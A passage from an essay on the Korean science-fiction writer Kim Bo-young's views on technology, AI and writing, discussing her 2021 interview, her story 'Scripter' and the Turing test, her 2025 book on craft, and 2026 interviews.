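Lim also asked how the pandemic had affected her writing. Kim said her daily life had hardly changed, since she lives in the mountains with few houses nearby and does most of her work online. She notices climate change more, as the vegetation around her and the crop cycle are changing quickly. She believes the pandemic and climate change have similar causes, though she didn't name them, and she expects that we will soon face "many problems that none of our existing methods can solve".

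The word "existing" leaves room for new methods, so the remark doesn't make her a pessimist about technology, but she didn't suggest that technology would supply them. Although AIs resolve catastrophes in two of her stories, she didn't mention machines when she talked about a real one. The thought that everything could end in an instant gave her more reason to value each day.

이 finds a more ambitious answer in recent novels by Kim Bo-young and Kim Choyeop: humanity can survive the environmental crisis only by changing itself. This would be a kind of new method, but it is a critic's reading of fiction, and Kim Bo-young may not recommend anything like it for the real world.

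### "Scripter" and the Turing test

Kim's story "Scripter" (2008) is about telling an AI from a human inside a game. It appears in *L'origine delle specie* (2023), the Italian edition of *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories*. Lim called the story a kind of Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

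An online game creates much the same situation without anyone planning it. A character may look the same whether a person or a program controls it, so players have to judge by what it says and does. In 2008, most computer-controlled characters repeated scripted lines, which usually revealed that they were programs. But a human player who is bored after killing the same monster for three hours can seem mechanical too.

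Hun's remark that humans tend to judge selfhood by resemblance could be an objection to the test. Passing shows that a machine resembles a person in conversation, but it doesn't settle whether the machine has a self. The remark is a character's opinion, though, and Kim may not share it.

Today most readers of "Scripter" would probably think of chatbots. When Lim brought up the story in 2021, Kim talked about how games work and didn't discuss whether a real program could pass for a person. There is therefore no earlier view on that question to compare with a later one.

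### After ChatGPT

Kim has no known public statements about generative AI, though she may well have made some, particularly in Korean. It is therefore unclear whether generative AI changed her views on technology.

None of the chapter titles in her November 2025 book mentions AI. Librairie Coréenne lists them in full, and they cover ideas, characters, settings, criticism, malicious comments and a writer's routine. She complains in the book about contest entries that open with an obscenity, but she is objecting to a cliché, not to entries written by AI.

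Her public appearances in 2026 don't fill the gap. Lee announced that the Korean writers' discussions at Les Utopiales would cover otherness, the body, humanity and nature, the logic of magic and the power of representation.

On 11 November 2026, the Italian magazine *Panorama* published Baroli's interviews with the novelists Kim Bo-young and Kim Choyeop, which are easy to mix up. The headline of Baroli's *Kim Cho-yeop* (2026) mentions AI and gives the temptation to simplify everything as the risk. This is Kim Choyeop's view. Baroli's introduction to the Kim Bo-young interview lists its subjects as science fiction, democracy, martial law, memory and Korean literature.

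President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and parliament voted before morning to end it. The decree placed the press and publishing under military control, so Kim may have meant literally that she could not have answered the magazine's questions if martial law had succeeded. Her remark concerns a government's power over what people say, whereas in 2021 she was talking about owners' power over what developers make.

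### Comparing 2021 with 2025

The book is a weaker guide to her recent views than its date suggests, because some of the opinions in it may be twenty years old. Its publisher presents it as a collection of methods that Kim has practised since her debut, and "On the Origin of Species" already followed the most important of them in 2005. Comparing the book with the 2021 interview therefore can't reliably show whether she has changed her mind or reconsidered the matter in the light of ChatGPT.

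Kim's complaint about investors is the only clear starting point for her views on the control of technology. She made it about games, though it would readily apply to AI companies, where researchers also depend on investors' money.

In the 2021 interview, Kim described machine minds, as characters, as logical and free of judgement. In the 2025 book, she wrote about what a self-aware robot would do to the world around it. These views are compatible because they concern different questions, and neither implies an opinion on whether a chatbot has a mind.

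She has talked only about how people write, so it is harder to tell whether she thinks machines can. In 2021 she told Lim that every night she watches the images her imagination produces until she falls asleep. The parts that take time are the research and turning the images into a form that other people can understand. In the book she says that creative work has no scores, rankings or comparisons.

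These remarks could support arguments for or against writing with AI. If images come freely and the work lies in making them understandable, a program that produces sentences could do much of that work. But Kim advises beginners to start from whatever makes them laugh or cry, and a program may have nothing like that to start from. Her view that there are no rankings is some comfort to human writers, since it means their work wouldn't be pointless even if a machine wrote better than most of them. That view wouldn't protect their income, though, and Kim already warns that writing may never pay as well as a full-time job.

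A man commissioned "I'm Waiting for You" for his marriage proposal, and his request was very specific, much like those people now give chatbots. Kim wrote the story as letters because they sound like conversation, and left a lot out so that the girlfriend wouldn't get bored and leave. The woman in the story has no part of her own because the man would be reading all of it aloud. Kim's first draft also had music cues.

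But as she wrote, Kim kept thinking about the parents waiting for their children aboard the *Sewol* ferry, which had been carrying hundreds of school pupils. Nobody had asked for this, and she told Lim that she felt a little apologetic towards the couple. While writing the companion story, "On My Way to You", she was thinking of her mother, who had died the year before. A chatbot can write about waiting parents if asked, but Kim wrote with them in mind because she could think about little else that year. She was describing her own experience, though, and made no claim about what a machine could do.

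"My stories always contain my present", she said in the same interview. She had planned *A Plagued Sea* as a homage to the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, with a disease modeled on plague and leprosy. Then COVID-19 broke out while she was writing, and it became part of the book. If she still works like this, generative AI will probably appear in her fiction eventually.
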